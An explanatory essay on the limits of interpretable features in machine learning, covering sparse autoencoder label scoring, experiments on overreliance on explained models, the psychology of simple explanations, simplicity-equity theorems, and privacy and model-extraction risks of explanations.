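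The usual label score can't detect when a label fails to distinguish between similar features, because it tests each feature separately. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of 101 features well, all 101 get a high score. McCann proposes testing labels on pairs of similar features. The scorer receives two passages, one that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, and must use the first feature's label to tell them apart. If "plural nouns" described both passages equally well, the scorer could only guess, whereas "plural nouns in algebra" might be specific enough. McCann has not yet run this test on a large set of automatically generated labels.

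### Good scores for untrained networks

A label score also needs a baseline for comparison. McCann cites a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet their features' labels scored about as well as those for trained models. McCann also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that random baselines matched trained sparse autoencoders on interpretability scores.

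A network with random weights still turns the word "coffee" into much the same numbers each time the word appears. A sparse autoencoder can pick out that pattern, an explainer can label it "coffee", and a scorer can predict where it will occur. The label correctly describes something in the text, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about coffee or uses the feature to decide what to write.

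A high score is therefore weak evidence about what a trained model has learned, at least without a comparison with a random model. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but this score can't distinguish them from features of random models. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change a feature and see what the model does.

### When a feature is active and what it does

McCann notes that Huang and colleagues had already shown that a high-scoring explanation of an individual neuron doesn't necessarily predict the effect of intervening on it. Researchers had tried to label neurons in the same way as features before sparse autoencoders became popular.

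Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are strong when the behaviour occurs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a feature ranked highly in this way can have little effect on the behaviour. In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word in "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method of this kind ranked one feature first among 39 candidates, but removing it hardly changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

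The main comparison covers four combinations of model and dictionary. It tests predictions of whether removing a feature would make an answer more or less likely, counting only removals that had some effect. Predictions from a linear probe, fitted to how the feature and the answer varied together, were right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradient were right in 91% to 97%.

The probe did worse than a coin toss, probably in part because it read only the last token. If a feature is active earlier in the sentence but not at the end, such a probe predicts no change, so it misses any rise or fall. The gradient avoids this because it follows how the model itself would respond to the change. Calculating it requires access to the model's weights, but anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder on a model already has access to its internal activity.

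Liu and Deng (2026) looked at which tokens each feature makes more likely, rather than at the texts that activate it, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They counted a feature as meaningful in this sense if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens and its top tokens were similar both in spelling and in the model's own representation. About 24% of the features in the smaller Gemma 2 model met these criteria, and 26% in the larger one.

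Those percentages depend heavily on where Liu and Deng set the limits. They placed each of the three limits at the median of one layer, so half of that layer's features pass any single test by design. The share passing all three would range from 12.5% if the tests were unrelated to 50% if they were identical. The experiments that followed are more informative. Liu and Deng removed features that had passed and compared them with features of similar size that had failed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the feature that had passed changed the score of the expected token more.

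Some of the features that failed may still influence which earlier words the model attends to, without promoting any particular token. A label such as "mentions of regulations" can't convey that role, even if it accurately describes the texts where the feature is active.

Even when a feature has the expected effect, the strength of that effect can be hard to control. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the words "My favorite sport is", and it completed the sentence with "baseball". Amplifying a tennis feature by a factor they call 1 changed the answer to soccer. At a factor of 2, the model wrote about tennis. They found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late ones it often did little.

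### Features as a source of hypotheses

Defenders can accept many of these criticisms and still find the features useful. Difference in means and linear probes need labelled examples of a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder can draw attention to a concept that nobody had considered. Researchers can then treat the feature's label as a hypothesis and test it with other evidence.

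Kantamneni and colleagues give an example from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it was also active on many sentences labelled grammatical. When the researchers read those sentences, many looked ungrammatical, which suggested that the labels might be wrong rather than the feature.

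They tested this suspicion by having three other language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and taking the majority vote. The vote disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. The language models may have been too strict, since an earlier check with human judges had found only 13% disagreement. But the test with language models didn't rely on the feature's label being correct, and it could have shown that the suspicion was unfounded.

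Another feature exposed a spurious correlation. It distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could do well on this dataset without learning anything about how people write.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary logistic regression could lead to the same discovery in both cases, though the sparse autoencoder came first. Logistic regression picked out many of the same doubtful sentences in CoLA. The classifier for ChatGPT's writing responded most strongly to punctuation when applied to a large collection of other text. The sparse autoencoder's remaining advantages are mostly practical. Published dictionaries come with labels and examples that a researcher can search, and they offer several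 separate clues, while a logistic regression gives one combined score.

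## Do simple features make people overconfident?

A wrong label or a misleading weight does little harm if readers notice it. Critics worry that people notice fewer problems when explanations are simple, because a few familiar words are easy to accept. To test this, researchers need to separate four outcomes that are easy to confuse: feeling that you understand a model, being able to predict its output, trusting it, and catching its mistakes.

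People can understand a model without trusting it. Suppose an app values every apartment at $1,000 per square foot. A buyer can work out that it will value a 700-square-foot apartment at $700,000 and still distrust it because it ignores the neighbourhood. Another buyer may trust an app with a good record without knowing how it works. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* says that people may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no purpose. It also suggests that trust should depend on which cases a model gets wrong. If the model fails on cases that people find easy, human supervision is worth having, but only if the supervisor notices the failures.

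### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured several of these outcomes in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. The simpler version of the model was

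price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a 540-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, the model predicts $630,000. A longer version kept these weights and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the model's prediction.

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, whichever version of the model they had. The researchers also chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in behaviour on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

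In the first experiment, they assigned 1,250 people at random to five groups of about 250. Four groups had two or eight features with visible or hidden weights, and the fifth had no model. After practising on ten apartments whose real prices they learned, participants with a model went through three steps for each of twelve new ones:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw the prediction and rated their confidence in it.
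3. They gave their own estimate of the selling price.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the two-feature model priced them badly. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the model predicted $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than it would have predicted for the same space with one bathroom.

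The table shows the main results from all four experiments. The second experiment repeated the first with prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. The changes in the other two are explained below.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,250 | 750 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Did two visible weights help people guess the model's output? | yes | yes | not tested | not tested |
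| Did people follow that version more closely than eight hidden weights on ordinary apartments? | no | no | no | not tested |
| Did visible weights make people worse at rejecting the price of the three-bathroom apartment? | yes | yes | no | yes, unless warned |

People who saw the two-feature formula could predict its output better than anyone else. But people who saw all eight weights did worse than every other group, including those who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed the eight-weight result after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results they had planned to test, though it appeared in both experiments that asked for such predictions.

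Being able to predict the model's output did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying it. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between the visible two-feature version and the hidden eight-feature version, so it could have missed a smaller difference.

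People's reported confidence also showed little sign of overconfidence. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than those with the hidden eight-feature model. In the second experiment, the difference was not significant.

### When the model was badly wrong

Seeing the weights made people worse at rejecting the $1.5 million prediction. Their own estimates stayed closer to it than those of people who saw no weights. The effect was small, however. The statistical tables from the first experiment imply an average difference of about $37,000. Whether people saw the weights explains only about 1% of the variation in how far they moved from the prediction in that experiment, and about 3% in the second.

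The results for the two-bathroom apartment are less consistent. In both experiments, people who saw the weights gave estimates further from the real price than people who didn't, but not significantly closer to or further from the model's prediction. People with any version of the model did worse on this apartment than people with no model, so hiding the weights did not remove the danger of relying on a bad prediction.

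The third experiment changed the order of events. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they had heard of the model, then saw its predictions and could revise their answers. The researchers measured how much people moved towards the model with

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of one third. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature model. Telling people that the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert also made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the formula's weights were no worse at rejecting the bad predictions.

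Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. A screen full of weights may distract people from the apartment, and making an estimate first gives them a chance to notice the extra bathrooms. The number already on the screen may also influence the final answer. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's guess of the model's prediction. People who knew the formula could correctly guess an absurdly high price, while people who couldn't see it tended to guess a more sensible one.

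The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the bad predictions, so making a guess first can't fully explain the effect. With the message, both groups did better, and people who saw the weights no longer differed significantly from those who didn't. The message's effect was less clear for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, where a small difference may have remained.

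In a pilot study, participants gave their own estimate before seeing each prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave prices closer to the model's next prediction, apparently because they had started to use its rule themselves. This usually improves their estimates, since the model is more accurate than they are, but it makes them less useful for checking the model. A person who has learned to add $350,000 for each bathroom will find a prediction of $1.5 million less surprising than someone who hasn't.

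These experiments provide less evidence about interpretable features than their results might suggest, because every group saw readable features such as bathrooms and square footage rather than columns like x12. The number of features did not strongly affect whether people caught the model's mistakes. The harm came from showing numerical weights to members of the public who were pricing a series of apartments.

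The researchers also used the same weights to find where the model would fail. They saw that $350,000 per bathroom was too much for a small apartment with several bathrooms, and designed their unusual cases around this error. A formula that distracts someone who has to make a quick decision may therefore help someone looking for a model's weaknesses.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Training doesn't necessarily protect people from these mistakes. Grote cites studies in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled clinicians, and notes that junior clinicians tend to defer to a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested people whose job is to build and check such models.

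Researchers used census records to predict who had earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and planted several common problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless developer might do with missing values. The model then predicted suspiciously high incomes at exactly that age. Of 11 data scientists at a large technology company, six received the graphs of an additive model and five received a boosted-tree model with SHAP explanations. The researchers asked them questions that led them towards each problem.

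| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion, but participants found only about 2.5 of the six problems on average and rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the peak at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

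The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw ordinary charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The survey comes close to directly testing whether people check readable names against what they know, because the names were all familiar but in the wrong places.

The false charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change their confidence in the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Few participants mentioned any suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not. Some participants made up stories to fit what they saw. One who saw false charts said that a college degree, a full-time private-sector job and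 marriage made a high income plausible.

Neither study included a group without charts, so they don't show that the charts made people more confident. They do show that an expert's feeling of understanding can be a poor guide to whether the expert has found the problems. But people with the interpretable additive model read its charts more accurately than people with SHAP read theirs, found them less tiring, and lost more confidence in the model when the charts were false.

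### Why a short explanation may persuade too much

Psychologists have found that people often prefer explanations with fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked 48 students about illnesses on an imaginary planet. In one version, an alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When students were asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% chose the single disease.

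That may have been a sensible choice. If each disease independently affects 10% of aliens, 10% have the disease that causes both symptoms, but only 1% have both of the other diseases. Many participants gave a similar reason, that one disease was more likely than two.

In later experiments, Lombrozo therefore told people how common the diseases were. Suppose that 10 of the planet's 750 aliens have the disease that causes both symptoms, and 100 have each of the other two diseases. If the diseases are independent, about 13 aliens have both of the others (750 × 100/750 × 100/750), so that explanation is slightly more likely. Most people would probably still choose the single disease. In these experiments, people generally did not prefer two diseases until that explanation was about four times as likely. Those who chose a single disease when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how common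 it was. But people could overcome the preference when the information left no doubt that two diseases were more likely.

The preference also depends on how causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults with three arrangements. The preference was strongest when people chose between one cause and two causes for a pair of separate effects, as in the alien problem. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed in the third arrangement.

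This matters for model explanations because many features usually combine to produce one prediction. A bank's model might refuse a loan because of moderate debt, a recent change of job and two late payments, none of which would have been enough alone. That is more like the arrangement with the modest preference than the alien with two symptoms. Loan applicants also usually receive only one explanation, so they can't compare it with a longer one. Lombrozo's results make it plausible that "low income" would satisfy an applicant too easily, but they don't show how often this happens.

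People also overestimate how well they understand things before they try to explain them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, first in a study of 16 graduate students and then in studies of larger groups of undergraduates. The effect was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they know a capital.

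A readable feature may make people overestimate how well they understand a model. A loan officer who sees "debt ratio" knows what the words mean and may feel they know how the model uses it. The officer could test this by predicting how the score would change if the ratio rose from 20% to 40%, and then checking. Questionnaires about features, such as the one by Rossberg and colleagues, measure something closer to Rozenblit and Keil's first rating, in which people judged their own understanding before trying to explain anything.

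However, explaining how a flush toilet works requires knowledge of parts that most people have never seen, whereas a two-feature formula has no hidden parts. Participants in the apartment experiments who saw that formula could predict its output better, so their sense of understanding the model was at least partly correct. They misjudged the apartment, which is a separate matter from understanding the model.

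### The feeling of clarity as a reason to stop

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021) why a feeling of clarity might be dangerous. People don't have time to investigate everything fully, so they need some signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen argues that this feeling often provides it. When ideas fit together and are easy to use and explain to others, people take this as a sign that they understand, and move on.

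People can feel that something is clear without really understanding it. Nguyen thinks that someone can deliberately produce this feeling, and gives conspiracy theories and bureaucratic scores as examples. Both offer simple categories that seem to explain a great deal. The mistake then tends to persist, because people who feel that a matter is clear have little reason to look for evidence that would correct them. On this view, when a developer hides race inside "socioeconomic factors", the familiar phrase shortens the explanation and may also discourage readers from asking what it includes.

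Kaur and colleagues' participant who accepted the peak at age 38 fits this account well, but the apartment experiments fit it less clearly. If clarity had stopped people from thinking, those who saw two weights should have been the most confident and the worst at catching mistakes. They were only slightly more confident, and not in the second experiment. People who saw eight weights were the worst at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments, which suggests that they had too much to read.

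The warning message could have helped people who had overlooked the bathrooms among all the numbers, or people who had seen them but felt no need to think further, so it doesn't show which problem they had. A better test would compare a vague but familiar composite, such as "neighbourhood quality", with the measurements behind it. If Nguyen is right, people who see the composite should ask fewer questions and miss more errors, even though they have less to read.

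### When simplicity is a good sign

A preference for simplicity isn't necessarily a bias. Lombrozo notes that complicated hypotheses are more prone to overfitting, which can also give simpler features an advantage in small samples. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists several formal arguments that favouring simple hypotheses leads to more accurate inference, better predictions or faster learning. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss the possibility that people use simplicity as a clue when they don't know the probabilities. For example, a doctor who knows that most diseases are rare but has no exact figures is right to consider a single disease before a combination of two.

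These arguments apply better to a model of the world than to a post hoc explanation of a model. Someone who wants to know why patients fall ill may have good reason to start with a simple hypothesis. But if a developer has trained a model on 400 features, we already know that the model is complicated. The fidelity of an explanation that mentions three of them depends on how much the other 397 affect the prediction, not on how short the explanation is. The developer can measure that effect.

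An interpretable model's explanation is the model's own formula, so its simplicity doesn't hide any of the calculation. However, a reader can't tell how well the formula predicts from how clear it looks. The apartment formula was clear and explained 82% of the variation in prices, but it valued the two-bathroom apartment at almost twice its sale price.

### Explanations that make mistakes easy to see

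Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain, so biases they can't control aren't the only reason they accept wrong answers. Earlier studies had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept. But in some of those studies, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, to check a list of calories for each ingredient in a meal, a person has to estimate the ingredients anyway.

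Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests had been right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path shown passed through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. In a maze that size, checking a highlighted path is far easier than searching the whole maze. In an extra analysis, the path also made people's answers more accurate.

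The form of the explanation mattered too. When the researchers gave the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. In a follow-up, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was too small to show that overreliance would always disappear, but the result suggests that people reject an answer if they can easily see that it is wrong.

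People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more. Another 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved. If the system is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right exit, checking earns people an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent more at the lower one. The highlighted path helped here as well.

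A list of features usually doesn't let readers check the answer this way. A path through a wall proves that the suggested exit is wrong, but "three bathrooms: +$1,050,000" shows only how the model reached its price. The reader still has to know that a tiny apartment with three bathrooms isn't worth that much. The maze explanations were also accurate by design, while a real explanation may have low fidelity. The study therefore shows that explanations can reduce overreliance, but it doesn't show that readable features normally do.

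Developers could still apply the same principle by showing the prices of similar apartments that have sold, or by warning that hardly any apartments in the training data had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Their third and fourth experiments give some support to the warning and the early estimate, but did not test showing the weights only on request.

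Users may not like the designs that help them most. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of methods that force people to think, such as making them wait before they see an explanation. These methods reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a developer who relied on their preferences could have chosen the version that left the most mistakes uncorrected.

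## Can interpretable features make a system less fair, less private or easier to game?

A misleading price estimate mainly harms the buyer who relies on it. But many models score people who never use them, such as job applicants, patients and borrowers, and the choice of features affects them too. Simplifying the features can push a disadvantaged group further down a ranking, and readable features can expose private information. People who know which features a model uses also know what to change to get a better score.

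Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplification can harm disadvantaged groups, though they accept that simple rules may be easier to audit. Many researchers expect interpretability to help with fairness. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, for example, argue that it can help people judge whether a model is fair.

### Ranking applicants with less information

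Their proofs concern a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits them from the top down. Each applicant has a list of features x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The true score f(x) measures what the decision-maker wants, such as future job performance. It depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features have the same true score regardless of group.

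Group D is disadvantaged because its members less often have the features that lead to high scores. If μ(x, A) is the share of all applicants who have features x and belong to group A, then whenever f(x) > f(x′),

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

In other words, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises at every step up the scale.

A simplified rule sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average true score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open. Dropping features produces such cells, as does a short decision tree. At least one cell must also mix applicants with different true scores, since otherwise the rule would give every applicant their true score.

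They judge rules by two measures. Efficiency is the average true score of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every possible number of places, and better on both for at least one number.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants compete for 60 places, and each applicant's true score depends only on the essay, with 1 for a strong essay and 0 for a weak one. Sixty of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged ones wrote strong essays.

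| How the college fills 60 places | Strong writers admitted, on average | Disadvantaged applicants admitted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws names at random | 45% | 50% |
| Admits the 30 strong disadvantaged writers, then draws at random | 68% | 71% |
| Draws at random from all the strong writers | 100% | 33% |
| Ignores essays and ranks by group | 60% | 0% |

In the second row, the 30 strong disadvantaged writers fill half of the 60 places. The other 30 places go to people drawn from the remaining 170 applicants, of whom 60 are strong writers and 70 are disadvantaged. On average, the draw adds 10.6 strong writers and 12.4 disadvantaged applicants. That makes about 41 strong writers and 42 disadvantaged applicants in total, both more than under a plain lottery.

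Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that every simple rule has an alternative that is both more efficient and better for the disadvantaged group. This goes beyond the proof that discarding detail can't reduce the lowest possible error, because it also covers the effect on the disadvantaged group.

The third row shows why people might not expect this. A college that compared only the lottery with the essay ranking would see a trade-off, because reading essays raises the share of strong writers to 100% but lowers the share of disadvantaged applicants from 50% to 33%. It might conclude that ignoring the essays was the fair choice. To get the better rule that the theorem guarantees, the college has to combine the essays with knowledge of each applicant's group, because ranking by the true score is not always that rule.

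### Why a better rule exists

The proof relies on applicants whom the simple rule ranks too low. If a cell contains both groups and mixes different true scores, some of its members from the disadvantaged group, D, have true scores above the cell's average. The decision-maker can take a few of them out of the cell and admit them earlier. This improves both measures because these applicants have high true scores and all belong to D.

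A harder case arises when a rule already uses group membership, so that every cell with mixed scores contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that at least one advantaged applicant must then receive a higher score than a disadvantaged applicant with identical features. The repair depends on the true score that the two share:

1. If it is at least as high as both of the scores the rule gave them, the disadvantaged applicant moves up.
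2. If it is no higher than either of those scores, the advantaged applicant moves down.
3. If it lies between them, both applicants move to their true score.

The proof moves only a small fraction of the people with those features, so the better rule may treat two members of the same group with identical features differently, for instance by lottery. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which every strict improvement has to do this. An institution might find such a rule hard to defend to someone who lost the lottery.

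### How simplification makes group membership useful

The second theorem is about a decision-maker who cares only about efficiency. If they can see every relevant feature, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help, because the true score doesn't depend on it. But if they use a simplified rule that ignores group and puts applicants with different true scores in the same cell, splitting the cells by group always improves efficiency and worsens equity.

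The fourth row of the table shows this. Without reading the essays, the college can still work out that 60% of advantaged applicants wrote strong ones, compared with 30% of disadvantaged applicants. Filling every place from the advantaged group raises the share of strong writers from 45% to 60% and shuts out all 30 of the strong disadvantaged writers. The proof follows from the definition of disadvantage, because the advantaged members of any mixed cell tend to have higher true scores. Their average is therefore higher, and they rank ahead of the disadvantaged members once the cell is split.

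Group membership can even be more useful than a real qualification. Suppose a job requires at least two of three skills. Each advantaged applicant has a 90% chance of having each skill, each disadvantaged applicant has a 10% chance, and the skills are independent. The groups are the same size, and the employer wants to hire half of all applicants but can check only one thing about each. If it hires everyone who has the first skill, 91% of those hired will be qualified. If it hires the whole advantaged group, 97% will be. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that group membership is the more useful criterion whenever the probabilities are extreme enough. An employer that checked all three skills would have no reason to consider group membership.

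Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the result with "ban-the-box" policies, which try to help people with past convictions by preventing employers from asking whether job applicants have criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in employer callbacks increased significantly where these policies took effect. According to Kleinberg and Mullainathan, one of the main interpretations is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

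In a hypothetical applicant pool, 10 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 black applicants have a criminal record. An employer that asks about records can see which 70 black applicants have none, but one that can't ask may treat every black applicant as having a 30% chance of a record. Like the strong disadvantaged writers, those 70 then can't show the information that would have helped them.

The comparison is only partial, because callbacks record what employers did. They can't show whether a criminal record predicts how well someone would do the job, or whether employers had accurate beliefs about how common records were. But the experiment does show that removing a feature to help a group can leave that group worse off if decision-makers can still see who belongs to it.

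### What the theorems don't cover

The better rule in the first theorem may have to use group membership, which the law often forbids when the group is defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that in many settings the groups reflect something that is lawful to consider, such as living in a poor area or having attended a school with few resources, and that admissions officers already take such things into account. Where the law does forbid it, they say, the analysis helps show what is lost under the ban. But the theorem is little help to a college that can't consider group membership. In the essay example, such a college could choose the lottery or the essay ranking, and neither beats the other on both measures.

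The definition of disadvantage is also demanding. It isn't enough for the advantaged group to have a higher average true score, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan show with an example. Scaled up to 1,000 applicants, it looks like this:

| Qualifications | True score | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 40 | 60 |
| First only | 0.60 | 60 | 20 |
| Second only | 0.20 | 60 | 70 |
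| Neither | 0.02 | 340 | 350 |

The advantaged group's average is slightly higher, at 0.182 against 0.174. If an employer sees only the first qualification, however, the comparison changes. Among applicants who have it, 60 of the 80 disadvantaged ones also have the second, compared with 40 of the 100 advantaged ones, so the disadvantaged average is higher (0.825 against 0.72). It is also slightly higher among applicants who lack the first qualification. Taking group membership into account would therefore favour disadvantaged applicants, which would raise both efficiency and equity. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses once people are sorted into categories. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open exactly how much disadvantage their theorems need.

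They also leave open whether the results extend to linear formulas. A weighted sum can give every combination of features its own score, so it doesn't simplify by grouping people into cells. The results therefore haven't been shown to cover many of the models people call interpretable, including logistic regression.

However, the second theorem holds for any rule that ignores group and gives one average score to people with different true scores, whether or not anyone can read the rule. A neural network that never received the essays would create the same incentive as a short decision tree without them. The better rule in the essay example is also easy to state, and "strong essay" is a readable feature. The harm comes from discarding information, so interpretable features cause it only when the developer has to discard information to get them.

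Both theorems also assume that the decision-maker knows the average true score in every cell. With a small sample, a developer's estimates for finer cells could be wrong enough to harm the applicants those cells were supposed to help. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that overfitting and the expense of collecting data can be good reasons to simplify, and present the loss of equity as a further drawback to weigh.

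Readable rules are easier to challenge, an advantage that the theorems don't measure. Someone who reads the college's rule can see that it leaves out essays and ask the college to consider them again. That is harder with a black-box model, or with an explanation that hides race inside a composite feature.

### What readable features reveal about people

Harder, Bauer and Park (2020) and Sheng and colleagues (2018) wrote the two papers in the 2022 literature review that raised drawbacks. Zytek and colleagues report that both papers found uninterpretable features may be preferable when privacy is important.

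An explanation that lists "takes medication for HIV: yes" reveals private information about the patient to everyone who sees the screen. If the feature were called x12, a receptionist who glanced at it would learn nothing. The patient's doctor may need to know about the medication, but a bank clerk or school administrator using a risk score usually doesn't need to see every fact behind it.

An obscure name gives only weak protection, though. Suppose a developer replaces two measurements, a and b, with two principal components:

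z₁ = 0.6a + 0.8b and z₂ = 0.8a − 0.6b

Anyone who learns the weights can undo this, because a = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ and b = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂. The components hide the measurements from a casual reader but not from an employee with access to the software. If the system keeps fewer components than measurements, the measurements generally can't be recovered exactly, though a good guess may still be possible.

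Making features easy to check can also reduce privacy. For instance, showing a patient's whole pulse signal alongside its average reveals more of the patient's record. Explanations based on similar cases, like those of KernelICL, show the user other people's data as well.

A published model can also reveal something about the people in its training data, even if nobody sees their individual records. For example, a hospital might publish a short decision tree with the number of patients at the end of each branch. One branch shows that 3 of 10 women over 80 from a particular village had a certain disease. After one more of these women joins the study, the hospital updates the tree and the figure becomes 4 of 11. A neighbour who knows that she joined can work out that she has the disease.

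A standard defence is differential privacy. The developer adds random noise to whatever is published, so that including or excluding any one person changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. For a simple count, a common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, so if ε is 1, the published number of patients with the disease will be off by about one person on average.

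The loss of accuracy depends mainly on the size of the group. An error of one person changes the disease rate by 10 percentage points in a branch with 10 patients, but by only 0.1 points in a branch with 1,000. Small groups therefore lose the most accuracy, and they may include the minorities whom a developer most wants to treat accurately.

The same arithmetic shows that simplifying a feature can improve privacy. "Over 65" reveals less about a person than a date of birth, and it puts more people in each group, so the noise distorts the results less. But splitting measurements into broad groups can make predictions much worse, as it did for hip fractures. Choosing a black-box model doesn't avoid the privacy problem, because a neural network's predictions also depend on its training data and may reveal some of it.

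### Explanations that help competitors copy a model

Explanations can also make it much easier to copy a model that a company wants to keep secret. In a model extraction attack, someone submits many invented cases to the model, records the answers and uses them to train a copy. If a lender only answers "refused", the attacker learns about one invented applicant, but adding "because your income is below $5,000" reveals how the model treats everyone with an income below that amount.

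*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* warns that this could lead companies to keep using black-box models with unfaithful explanations. It proposes a method called Faithful Defense for models made of if-then rules. The method adds further true conditions about the applicant, chosen so that the explanation fits as few people in the training data as possible. For example, the lender might say "because your income is below $5,000 and you are 20 or younger". This is accurate, since the model refuses everyone who meets both conditions, but it hides that the model also refuses older people with the same income. If an earlier explanation also fits a new case, the lender repeats it and reveals nothing more about the model.

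A 20-year-old who receives that explanation might reasonably wait a few months, apply again at 21 and be refused again because of the same income. The method includes a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but the applicant can't learn from it that age made no difference.

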